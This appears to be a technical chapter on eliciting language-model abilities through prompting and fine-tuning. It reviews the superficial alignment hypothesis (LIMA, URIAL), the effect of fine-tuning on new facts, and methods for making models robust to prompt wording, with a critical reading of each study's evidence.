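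Both approaches depend on what a prompt can get the model to do. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's play at tic-tac-toe, but the model still played poorly, and the number of different games in 200 against one opponent fell from 96 to 6. The study concludes that further improvement requires changing the weights. GEPA may have missed a better prompt, but distilling the one it found would mainly train the model to play in the same narrow way. Askell and colleagues expected such a limit, because a prompt may only get a model to imitate a blend of its training text. RLHF, which can follow distillation, doesn't need a prompt that already produces the desired response, as long as the model sometimes writes a better response and the reward model scores it higher.

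## LIMA and URIAL: how little training is enough

Anthropic's fourteen invented conversations made a base model act like an assistant, whether they stayed in the prompt or their effect was trained into the weights. Perhaps, then, the training that turns a base model into an assistant never adds much. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the first stage of training on large amounts of text. Alignment, their term for the later training, then teaches the model which formats to use with people. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

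The hypothesis makes one claim about style, facts and reasoning together, but the evidence for each is quite different.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. They took 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of benchmark tasks.

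LIMA's training set was meant to combine varied requests with responses in a single style. From Stack Exchange, the researchers took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. In the responses they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

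Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA's response preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

Ties count for LIMA here, so people preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. These models were also built on different base models. In a cleaner comparison, people tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

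In smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of 7-billion-parameter models from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no difference.

The best evidence for the hypothesis came from conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed in 15 of 42 replies in longer conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model how dialogue works from scratch. However, the researchers graded only ten test conversations with each version.

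### Three examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning affects a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a tuned model write its most probable response to a request. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen.

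Across 1,000 requests, the base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", or the start of a greeting, a refusal or a closing reminder. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size.

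These percentages understate the effect of tuning. The base model was always continuing the tuned model's text, and a response that has begun well is easier to continue well. Even with this help, the two models disagreed on about 45 tokens in every 200, and a single different token can change everything after it. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how.

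Lin and colleagues' second experiment is a more direct test. Their method, URIAL, leaves the weights alone and puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request: a description of a helpful, honest assistant and three solved examples. The example answers restate the question, often give a numbered list, and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages:

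| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three fixed examples closed most of the gap for the weakest base model and all of it for the other two. The smaller Llama-2 averaged only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no description of the assistant.

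The grading probably favoured URIAL. Lin and colleagues modelled its examples partly on ChatGPT's habits, such as numbered lists, and used OpenAI's models as graders. People agreed with the automatic judgements in 87.8% of direct comparisons, but people may like numbered lists too. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and software agents. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) cites *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) for the finding that instruction tuning on better base models can outperform examples in the prompt.

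### Training on answers without the requests

Hewitt and colleagues removed even more of the training signal by deleting the requests from LIMA's dataset and training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the responses alone. This data did not show which response suits which request. Yet the response-only model won 43.3% of automatic comparisons with a model trained on the complete examples, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. The result was almost the same for an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining.

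The likely explanation is that the base model already links requests to suitable responses but gives all responses a low probability. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a probability of 98% to another request, 1.8% to the recipe and 0.2% to an answer about something else. If training on responses makes both answers 1,000 times as likely relative to another request, the recipe rises to about 86% and the irrelevant answer only to about 10%, so the training doesn't have to show which answer belongs to the request.

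Hewitt and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation. Given a request, the Llama-2 base model assigned a higher probability to the matching response than to a response to another request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model.

Narrow training data also worked to some extent. Models trained only on poems or school mathematics problems won about 23% of comparisons and usually answered unrelated requests in ordinary prose. The mathematics model still tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. Training on chess games was the exception, because the model answered almost everything with a chess game.

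Hewitt and colleagues even got a 24.4% win rate without training, by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. But a 24% win rate is a low standard, and they considered only one of the three sample answers they published really good.

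The hypothesis holds up well for style. A base model needs very little to start answering requests like an assistant, though more careful training still produces better answers.

### Reasoning improves with more data

LIMA relied mainly on human preferences as evidence, and these are a poor test of ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate a stronger model's responses. Imitation improved their style and adherence to instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing how much smaller these gains were. This weakens LIMA's evidence more than its hypothesis, since the study also concludes that the way to get better open models is to start from better base models.

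Raghavendra and colleagues measured the same problem directly. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on LIMA's examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task. They scored the answers for accuracy and also had GPT-4o choose between them, using LIMA's instructions for judges:

| Test | Measure | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
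| School mathematics | Preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by the judge | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often, apparently because it answered like a chatbot.

The researchers then varied the number of task examples. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics. Across several tasks and model families, each tenfold increase in examples multiplied accuracy by a roughly constant factor. (This can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%.)

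These results refute the claim that a small set of examples is enough for every task, but they don't show that the extra examples taught the model to reason. Each model was trained on its data three times, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. Raghavendra and colleagues also did not report whether the base model could solve the same problems when given several attempts. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 could solve nearly all the school mathematics problems when given several attempts.

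Part of the dispute arises because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague terms. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. By this standard, much of alignment is superficial, but reasoning and the use of context require changes beyond the final layer.

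Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to restrict the term to one layer. They define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ and with access to a model θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so we can use the definition to compare the evidence from LIMA and URIAL on the same scale. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with the model but would need a long one without it. For example, a program of about 545 bytes raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics.

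Under this definition, Raghavendra and colleagues' results are compatible with the hypothesis, because a higher target score may require a longer program. But the definition sets no limit on how long a "short" program can be, and it no longer separates style from reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can also find only upper limits on program length, because a shorter program than the one they find may exist.

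Pretraining probably supplies much of the multi-step reasoning ability needed for school mathematics, but reliable performance seems to take far more than a change of style. Conclusions about harder problems need other evidence, which is discussed in the section on reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### New facts in a small training set

Fine-tuning can add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3 on 100 news events that happened after its training data ended, then asked questions that combined an event with an older fact, such as who is the father of Spotify's most-streamed artist of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained on multi-step questions, it rose from 27% to 55%. The experiment did not measure what happened to the model's other knowledge.

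Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did measure this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S base model. To find out which facts the model could already produce, they ran each question with ten different prompts and collected 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of different kinds of fact and tested them on questions that were not in the training data.

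The table gives accuracy in percent. "Top answer" means the model's most probable answer under a given prompt.

| Facts used for training | All questions, stopped early | All questions, full training | Best-known facts, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
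| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through training data made up of unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the best-known facts right, although its top answer to each had always been right before. Training that stopped after 5 to 10 passes did little harm, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones and had learned few of them by then.

In training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted the results well:

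accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Learning all of a set that is half unknown therefore gives accuracy about 4 points lower than learning only the known half. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

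Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the errors to forgetting. In its experiment, accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model knew about others, while the new facts took longer to learn. The difference matters for elicitation because a better prompt might recover facts hidden by a bad habit, but not facts that training has erased.

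Trainers can stop training early or remove unknown facts from the data. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training set was unknown and training stopped early, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share it got right overall fell from 43% to about 36%. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training reduces the problem. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that mixing in old knowledge throughout training helped only partly.

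Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and very short answers, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other studies that found the same effect in longer responses and in individual claims within instruction data. The effect is a particular risk for small training sets, because trainers often repeat them many times. Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's examples for quality and style, without checking whether LLaMA knew the facts in them. They used versions of the model saved after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, which may have limited any damage.

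The hypothesis largely holds for facts, since pretraining supplies most of a model's factual knowledge and fine-tuning is a slow and risky way to add more. But fine-tuning also affects how much of that knowledge the model uses. Training a model on facts it sometimes got right worked better than training it on facts it always got right. The questions and answers had the same form in both cases, so the benefit can't have come from style alone.

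## Fine-tuning on many wordings of the same request

A model fine-tuned for one task with a single fixed instruction may come to depend on that exact wording. Researchers have proposed several ways to vary the wording during training, but how much these methods help depends on how well a model trained on a single wording already handles others.

### One fixed instruction

Choi measured this with passage ranking. For each search query, the software ranks 100 candidate passages by how much more probability the model gives to "Relevant" than to "Irrelevant". The score is higher when relevant passages come near the top. Choi used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-following Qwen3 models on 10,000 query-passage pairs. One set of runs used a short instruction throughout, and another used a long instruction with a detailed definition of relevance. Choi then tested every model on the same ten paraphrases,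 none identical to a training instruction.

The table gives the mean score over the ten paraphrases and the standard deviation between them, averaged over three training runs:

| Qwen3 model | Measure | Before | Short instruction | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Mean | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | Mean | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 |
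| | Standard deviation | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | Mean | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 |
| | Standard deviation | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

In the two smaller models, the standard deviation fell by 54% to 71%, and the score rose under every paraphrase. Scores became more consistent because they rose most under the paraphrases where they had been lowest. For example, the smallest model's score on its worst paraphrase rose from 0.20 to 0.48 after training with the short instruction.

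The 8-billion-parameter model varied little to begin with. Its standard deviation fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the long one, but neither change was statistically reliable. The difference between the two changes was reliable (0.0103, 95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173) and had the same sign in all three pairs of runs. Comparing the short instruction with a third, also longer one gave almost the same difference. After training with the long instruction, the model did slightly worse than before on two paraphrases, including the very brief "Does the passage answer the query?" Choi's instructions differed in both length and strictness, so it isn't clear which mattered. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed the same tendency, though not reliably, and Mistral-7B did not.

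Choi did not investigate why the smaller models became so much steadier. One plausible reason is that an instruction repeated in every example carries no information, so the model can learn to recognize the task from the query and passage alone. Snell and colleagues' distilled student similarly ignored index numbers that always came with the same kind of input. If so, the benefit would be limited to the task in the training data. The forced-choice scoring may also make the improvement look larger than it is.

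### Changing the prompt during training

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, expected a fixed instruction to do more harm. (Chenxing Wei, who led this work, is not the Wei who led FLAN.) Their method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, keeps the ordinary supervised loss and changes only the prompts:

1. Ten language models write candidate prompts for the task. They write half of them after seeing examples by people and half without, so the pool includes some mediocre prompts.
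2. The researchers set aside one prompt in nine for testing.
3. During training, the software draws a prompt at random, uses it for a fixed number of steps, and then draws another.

They tested this on Meta's LLaMA3-8B with LoRA. The figures are averages over five tests of reasoning and reading, using only the prompts set aside for testing:

| Training | Accuracy | Standard deviation between prompts |
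|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One prompt written by people | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| One prompt chosen by a search program | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| PAFT | 87.6% | 1.6 |

Compared with no training, fine-tuning with the fixed prompt written by people lowered the standard deviation on all five tests, which agrees with Choi's results for small models. The paper's results therefore don't support its claim that ordinary fine-tuning often makes models less robust to wording. Varying the prompt lowered the standard deviation much further and also raised accuracy.

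This is good evidence for a developer with a single task. It is weaker evidence about prompts from strangers, because the test prompts came from the same ten models as the training prompts. It also doesn't show whether a model trained this way would be more consistent across wordings of a task it wasn't trained on.

### Adding a penalty for inconsistency

Sadrieh's master's thesis tested that harder case by comparing template mixing to two methods that add a term to the loss and two new methods that combine gradients differently.

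Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL) penalizes a model for giving different probabilities under different wordings. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) argues that adding reworded examples to the training data isn't enough, because the ordinary loss treats each one separately and ignores their shared meaning. The original method compares a clean request with one altered version. Sadrieh's version compares every pair of templates:

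L = L_CE + λ × average of JS(p_A, p_B) over all pairs of templates A and B

L_CE is the ordinary supervised loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each template, p is the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one wording and 50% under another, with "no" taking the rest. The divergence is then about 0.10. It would be zero if both wordings gave "yes" 10%, even if "yes" were the right answer, so only the supervised loss keeps the model from becoming consistently wrong. The balance between the divergence and the supervised loss therefore matters. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), a companion paper without the gradient methods, reports that raising λ from 1 to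 100 on the smallest Qwen3 model lowered its average Rouge-L score from 0.51 to 0.35.

CoIN, short for contrastive instruction tuning, works on hidden states instead of probabilities. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network. Sadrieh cites earlier work showing that models tend to give similar hidden states to prompts with similar words, even when the meanings differ. CoIN tries to make meaning count for more. It takes one example under one template, the same example under another template, and two renderings of a different example, one of which has the first template. The loss is

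L = L_CE + λ × L_contrast

L_contrast = −log[e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two renderings of the same example, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the first rendering and one of the other example's renderings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The constant τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If s⁺ is 0.80 and the two values of s⁻ are 0.85 and 0.60, the contrastive loss is about 1.32. If training raises s⁺ to 0.90 and lowers the 0.85 to 0.70, the loss drops to about 0.02.

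Both penalties require templates with the same target reply. The two T0 templates quoted earlier could not be paired, because one is answered with "No" and the other with "False". So for each dataset, Sadrieh kept the largest group of templates with matching replies. In the thesis, the other multi-template methods were trained on the same groups.

### When wordings pull the weights in different directions

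The new methods address a side effect of mixing wordings that Sadrieh calls gradient interference. A gradient measures how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The software normally averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch before updating the weights. If the batch contains the same examples under several templates, their gradients may partly cancel.

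An invented case with two templates and three weights shows the effect:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient under template A | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| Gradient under template B | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| Plain average | 7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompt-TIES | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The two templates give gradients with opposite signs for weights 2 and 3. Each gradient has a length of 9, since √(8² + 4² + 1²) = 9 and √(6² + 3² + 6²) = 9, but their average has a length of only about 7.4, which is 17% less.

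Prompt-TIES, which Sadrieh adapted from a method for merging separately fine-tuned models, combines the gradients in three steps:

1. **Trim.** It sets the smallest 20% of each template's values to zero. Three values can't be divided into fifths, so suppose that only the −1 goes.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, it adds up the remaining values and keeps the sign of the total. The totals are 14, 1 and 6, so all three signs are positive.
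3. **Average.** It averages only the remaining values with the elected sign. Weight 1 gets (8 + 6)/2 = 7, weight 2 gets 4 and weight 3 gets 6.

In the first step, Prompt-DARE instead drops 20% of the values at random and multiplies the rest by 1.25, which leaves each value unchanged on average.

The plain average is still a reasonable choice because it gives the direction that lowers the average loss over the templates fastest. Its value of 0.5 for weight 2 reflects a real disagreement between the templates, and the large step Prompt-TIES takes there helps template A but hurts template B. Sadrieh also cites large studies in which properly tuned ordinary training matched specialized methods for combining gradients from different tasks. Experiments are needed to determine whether merging helps.

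Sadrieh measured the interference while training the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For 57% of its weights, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs, and averaging the gradients lost 20% of their magnitude. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, measured on its LoRA weights, were 64% and 17.5%. The conflict was greatest in the early layers and declined with depth, as expected if it came from surface wording that later layers abstract away.

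It is hard to judge whether 57% is high. With five templates and random signs, 94% of weights would show a conflict, and the gradients' average cosine similarity was 0.54, so they pointed in broadly the same direction. Ordinary batches also average over different examples, and their gradients presumably conflict too. Without a measurement of that conflict for comparison, the 57% figure doesn't show that wording is an unusual obstacle to training.

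### Results on new tasks

Sadrieh trained the four base models on datasets like T0's and tested them on datasets from T0's held-out tasks. Three of the methods used ordinary supervised loss with several templates and differed only in how they filled the batches. "Shuffled" mixes all examples and templates at random. "One at a time" uses one template per batch, much as PAFT does. "All together" puts every version of an example in the same batch, as the merging methods also do.

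The first number in each cell is the average Rouge-L score times 100. The second is the conditional local variance, which shows how much the score on a solvable problem changes between templates:

| Training | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First template only | 48.1; 0.149 | 52.1; 0.133 | 63.8; 0.036 | 58.5; 0.033 |
| Shuffled | 52.2; 0.114 | 54.8; 0.124 | 65.8; 0.031 | 59.9; 0.033 |
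| One at a time | 54.0; 0.115 | 53.9; 0.124 | 64.9; 0.029 | 58.0; 0.033 |
| All together | 50.4; 0.119 | 54.7; 0.111 | 64.0; 0.034 | 56.1; 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1; 0.124 | 51.1; 0.143 | 65.5; 0.022 | 56.9; 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0; 0.119 | 54.5; 0.130 | 64.3; 0.035 | 59.4; 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0; 0.067 | 54.1; 0.056 | 64.3; 0.026 | 55.0; 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1; 0.063 | 54.0; 0.056 | 63.7; 0.029 | 54.6; 0.033 |

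Simple mixing gave the best average score on every model, with shuffling best on three of them and one template at a time best on the small Llama. Mixing did much less to reduce the variance.

Gradient merging roughly halved the variance in the two small models, where training changed all the weights. On the small Qwen model, it reduced accuracy only slightly. Sadrieh claims merging was also the most accurate method there, but the thesis's table shows that shuffling scored slightly higher. On the small Llama, Prompt-TIES scored 2 points below shuffling and 4 points below training on one template at a time.

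The size of this improvement depends on the scoring. The variance is halved only under the measure in which Sadrieh counted a problem as solvable if the model's best answer reached a Rouge-L score of 0.375, which allows for a partial match. If at least one template must produce a perfect match, Prompt-TIES lowers the variance by 25% on the Llama and 35% on the Qwen, compared with the same batches without merging. With forced choice, it lowers the variance by only 11% and 2%. Merging therefore seems to have steadied what the small models wrote much more than how they ranked the options, though that still matters to people who read the models' text.

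Sadrieh also looked at individual answers to problems from COPA, in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under all seven templates for four of six problems, and three of those four answers were correct. But these were the six problems on which the shuffled model had been least consistent, so almost any other model would have looked more consistent on them.

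In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, merging gradients with Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by less than half, from 0.034 to 0.026, while PPCL reached 0.022 without merging any. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, citing a finding that the updates of separately fine-tuned LoRA models don't correspond parameter by parameter. That explanation is uncertain, because here all the templates were training the same two LoRA matrices. Model size could be responsible instead, since the small models had full fine-tuning and the large ones had LoRA.

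The results for Qwen3-8B are even harder to interpret. Merging gave it about the same variance as the other methods and the lowest scores in the table. Training on only the second template of each dataset gave the lowest variance of any run, 0.029, but that model scored almost 8 points lower than the shuffled one. LoRA changed the large Llama's output layer but not Qwen3-8B's. Sadrieh suspects that this made Qwen3-8B behave differently and advises caution about all of that model's results.

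### How many wordings, and which

Choi's contrast between two training instructions raises the question of whether one good wording would provide the benefit. Sadrieh tested this on the two small models, using the shuffled run to identify the best and worst template for each dataset. The small Qwen model scored slightly higher when trained on the worst templates (54.1) than on the best (53.2). The small Llama scored higher when trained on a random template for each dataset (49.4) than on either selected set (44.9 and 42.1). The same template was best for both models on only about 30% of the datasets.

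Adding templates worked more reliably. Going from one template per dataset to an average of 6.3 raised the small Qwen's score from 52.1 to 54.9 and the small Llama's from 48.1 to 54.1. But the Llama did worse with three templates than with two, so adding a template doesn't always help. On familiar tasks, where the effect was clearer, most of the gain came from the first few templates. BigScience had found a similar pattern with T0.

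The difference between familiar and new tasks helps explain why PAFT's improvement was large and Sadrieh's was small. On new examples from the training tasks, with the training templates, shuffling reduced the variance in Sadrieh's tests by 52% to 75% in three models and by 28% in Qwen3-8B, compared with training on the first template. On new tasks, it reduced the variance by 23% and 7% in the small models and by 14% in the large Llama, but not at all in Qwen3-8B. PAFT tested new prompts only on familiar tasks. Neither study's results support the hope that training on many wordings of some tasks makes a model insensitive to wording in general.

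### Why the added penalties did so little

PPCL and CoIN both changed what they were meant to change, but the changes didn't carry over to where a user would need them.

On the training tasks, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between templates in the small Llama was 0.109 after training on one template, 0.032 after shuffling and 0.024 with PPCL, so most of the gain in agreement came from varying the templates. On new tasks, the divergence was 0.070 after training on one template, 0.084 after shuffling and 0.088 with PPCL, so PPCL produced the least agreement there even though it trains for agreement most directly. In the large Llama, some of the benefit carried over to new tasks, which fits its better results there.

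CoIN computes its loss from the hidden state at the last token of the answer. There, versions of the same example were closer to each other than to other examples by a margin of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.06 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llamas. Matching versions share an answer and non-matching ones have a different answer, so the model may be able to lower the loss by grouping hidden states by answer, without representing the request any better.

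Sadrieh tried moving the loss to the last token of the prompt in the two small models. The margin at that point rose to 0.61 in both, from 0.21 in the Llama and 0.08 in the Qwen. But the Llama's score barely changed, the Qwen's fell by 4.4 points, and neither model became steadier. This is the most useful result about CoIN because methods with larger margins at the end of the prompt had also scored higher, yet increasing the margin directly did not raise scores here.

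These results don't refute the original studies. Choi describes CoIN as a way to improve performance on unseen instructions, and PPCL was originally designed for agreement between a request and an altered copy of it. Sadrieh adapted PPCL to many templates, tuned its penalty on only one model in the thesis, and used CoIN's original settings unchanged, so better tuning might help. So far, though, simple mixing usually does as well or better on new tasks and takes less work.

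### A second set of runs

Sadrieh and Štefánik repeated the comparison without gradient merging, and this time most methods trained on all the templates, including those with different replies. Their results support the general case for mixing templates but make the finer rankings look unreliable. The thesis recommends shuffling and finds that PAFT's schedule rarely leads, while the paper finds that training on one template at a time gives the most dependable gains under the worst template, and recommends either that schedule or shuffling. With PPCL, the large Llama's score under its worst templates was 7 points above the single-template baseline in the thesis and 5 points below it in the paper. The significance tests in both works resample test problems, not training runs, so they can't measure how much a result would change if the same model were trained again.

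The paper also deals with an unfairness in the thesis. Both works gave each method one pass through its data, and a dataset with six templates provides six times as many training examples as the same dataset with one. Mixing therefore came with far more training steps. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the two small models on a single template for five passes, to roughly match the number of steps:

| Training | Qwen 0.6B, average | Qwen 0.6B, worst template | Llama 1B, average | Llama 1B, worst template |
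|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, one pass | 51.4 | 30.8 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| One template, five passes | 51.9 | 35.4 | 49.4 | 24.2 |
| One at a time, one pass | 56.3 | 44.9 | 53.4 | 36.3 |

Extra training steps account for about a third of the gain under the worst template for the Qwen model and a fifth for the Llama model. The rest seems to come from the variety of wordings. The researchers did not run this check on the 8-billion-parameter models, where the gains were smaller.

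They also compared training with prompting alone, by putting four solved examples before each question. This raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's average score from 43.4 to 66.0. Training on one template gave 63.4, and the best method that trained on several gave 67.3. On the other three models, prompting with examples scored lower than single-template training. The comparison somewhat favoured prompting, because the examples came from the test datasets and included the right answers.

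Even after training on many templates, the gap in scores between the best and worst templates in the paper was still 40% to 57% of the average score. Some of that gap may arise because Rouge-L penalizes rephrased answers.

No model in these experiments had more than 9 billion parameters, and most of the test tasks called for a label or a short answer. Rewording a request can change the content, length or structure of a long reply, and none of the measures here would capture that well. The thesis and the paper also cover only supervised fine-tuning, whereas developers of finished models usually follow it with reinforcement learning. Every method here needs a correct answer for each training example, though some of the consistency methods in the next section do not.

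## Consistency training without labels

Many requests have no written correct response to train on, but consistency training doesn't need one. It trains a model to respond alike to prompts that differ in ways that should not matter, and the model's own responses to some of those prompts can serve as targets for the others. This makes training data easy to produce, but the outcome depends on which of its own responses the model copies.

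### A vote across wordings

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) chooses the target by majority vote. It gives the model a question in several wordings and records which of the possible answers the model gives the highest probability for each wording. If more than half of the wordings lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the label for all of them. Otherwise the method skips the question.

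Two invented questions, each asked in five wordings, illustrate how consistency training without labels can succeed or fail. The correct answers are W, the chemical symbol for tungsten, and K, the symbol for potassium.

| Question | Answers before training | Label | Accuracy, before and after | Agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol for tungsten | W, W, W, W, Tu | W | 80%, 100% | 60%, 100% |
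| Symbol for potassium | P, P, P, K, K | P | 40%, 0% | 40%, 100% |

Agreement is the chance that two different wordings, picked at random, lead to the same answer. For tungsten, four of the five answers match, so 6 of the 10 possible pairs match and agreement is 60%. If training succeeds completely, both questions reach perfect agreement, but the model now gets potassium wrong under every wording.

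The main part of the loss is the ordinary supervised loss, with the voted answer in place of the correct one. A second part selects the wordings under which the model gave the voted answer most confidently. It moves the model's probabilities under the other wordings towards the average for the selected ones, and draws the probabilities under the selected ones closer together. An older method, swarm distillation, pulled the probabilities under all the wordings towards each other, whether they favoured right or wrong answers, and Cao and colleagues had found that it lowered performance.

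Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using the eleven datasets BigScience had used to test T0. Agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points, and the standard deviation between wordings fell by 3.3 points. The average F1 score, which reflects both how many cases of a label the model finds and how often it is correct when it uses that label, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the voted answers alone gave almost the same improvements (11.7, 3.1 and 8.4 points), so the second part of the loss contributed little.

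On HellaSwag, the F1 score rose from 35 to 70 although the training data contained no correct answers. The model must already have been able to pick many of the right endings, so the gain looks like elicitation. However, the researchers used forced-choice scoring, so training may mostly have repaired a poor fit between the listed answers and the templates. They also used correct answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the procedure did use some labels.

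The vote was least reliable on datasets where the model was already weak. On WiC, which tests word senses, the agreement of a Llama model of the same size rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its F1 score fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

The gains carried over to other tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairings and agreement rose in 64. These results look better than Sadrieh's with supervised consistency losses, but Sadrieh's comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning. Hejabi and colleagues compared their results with the model before this training, which is an easier baseline to beat.

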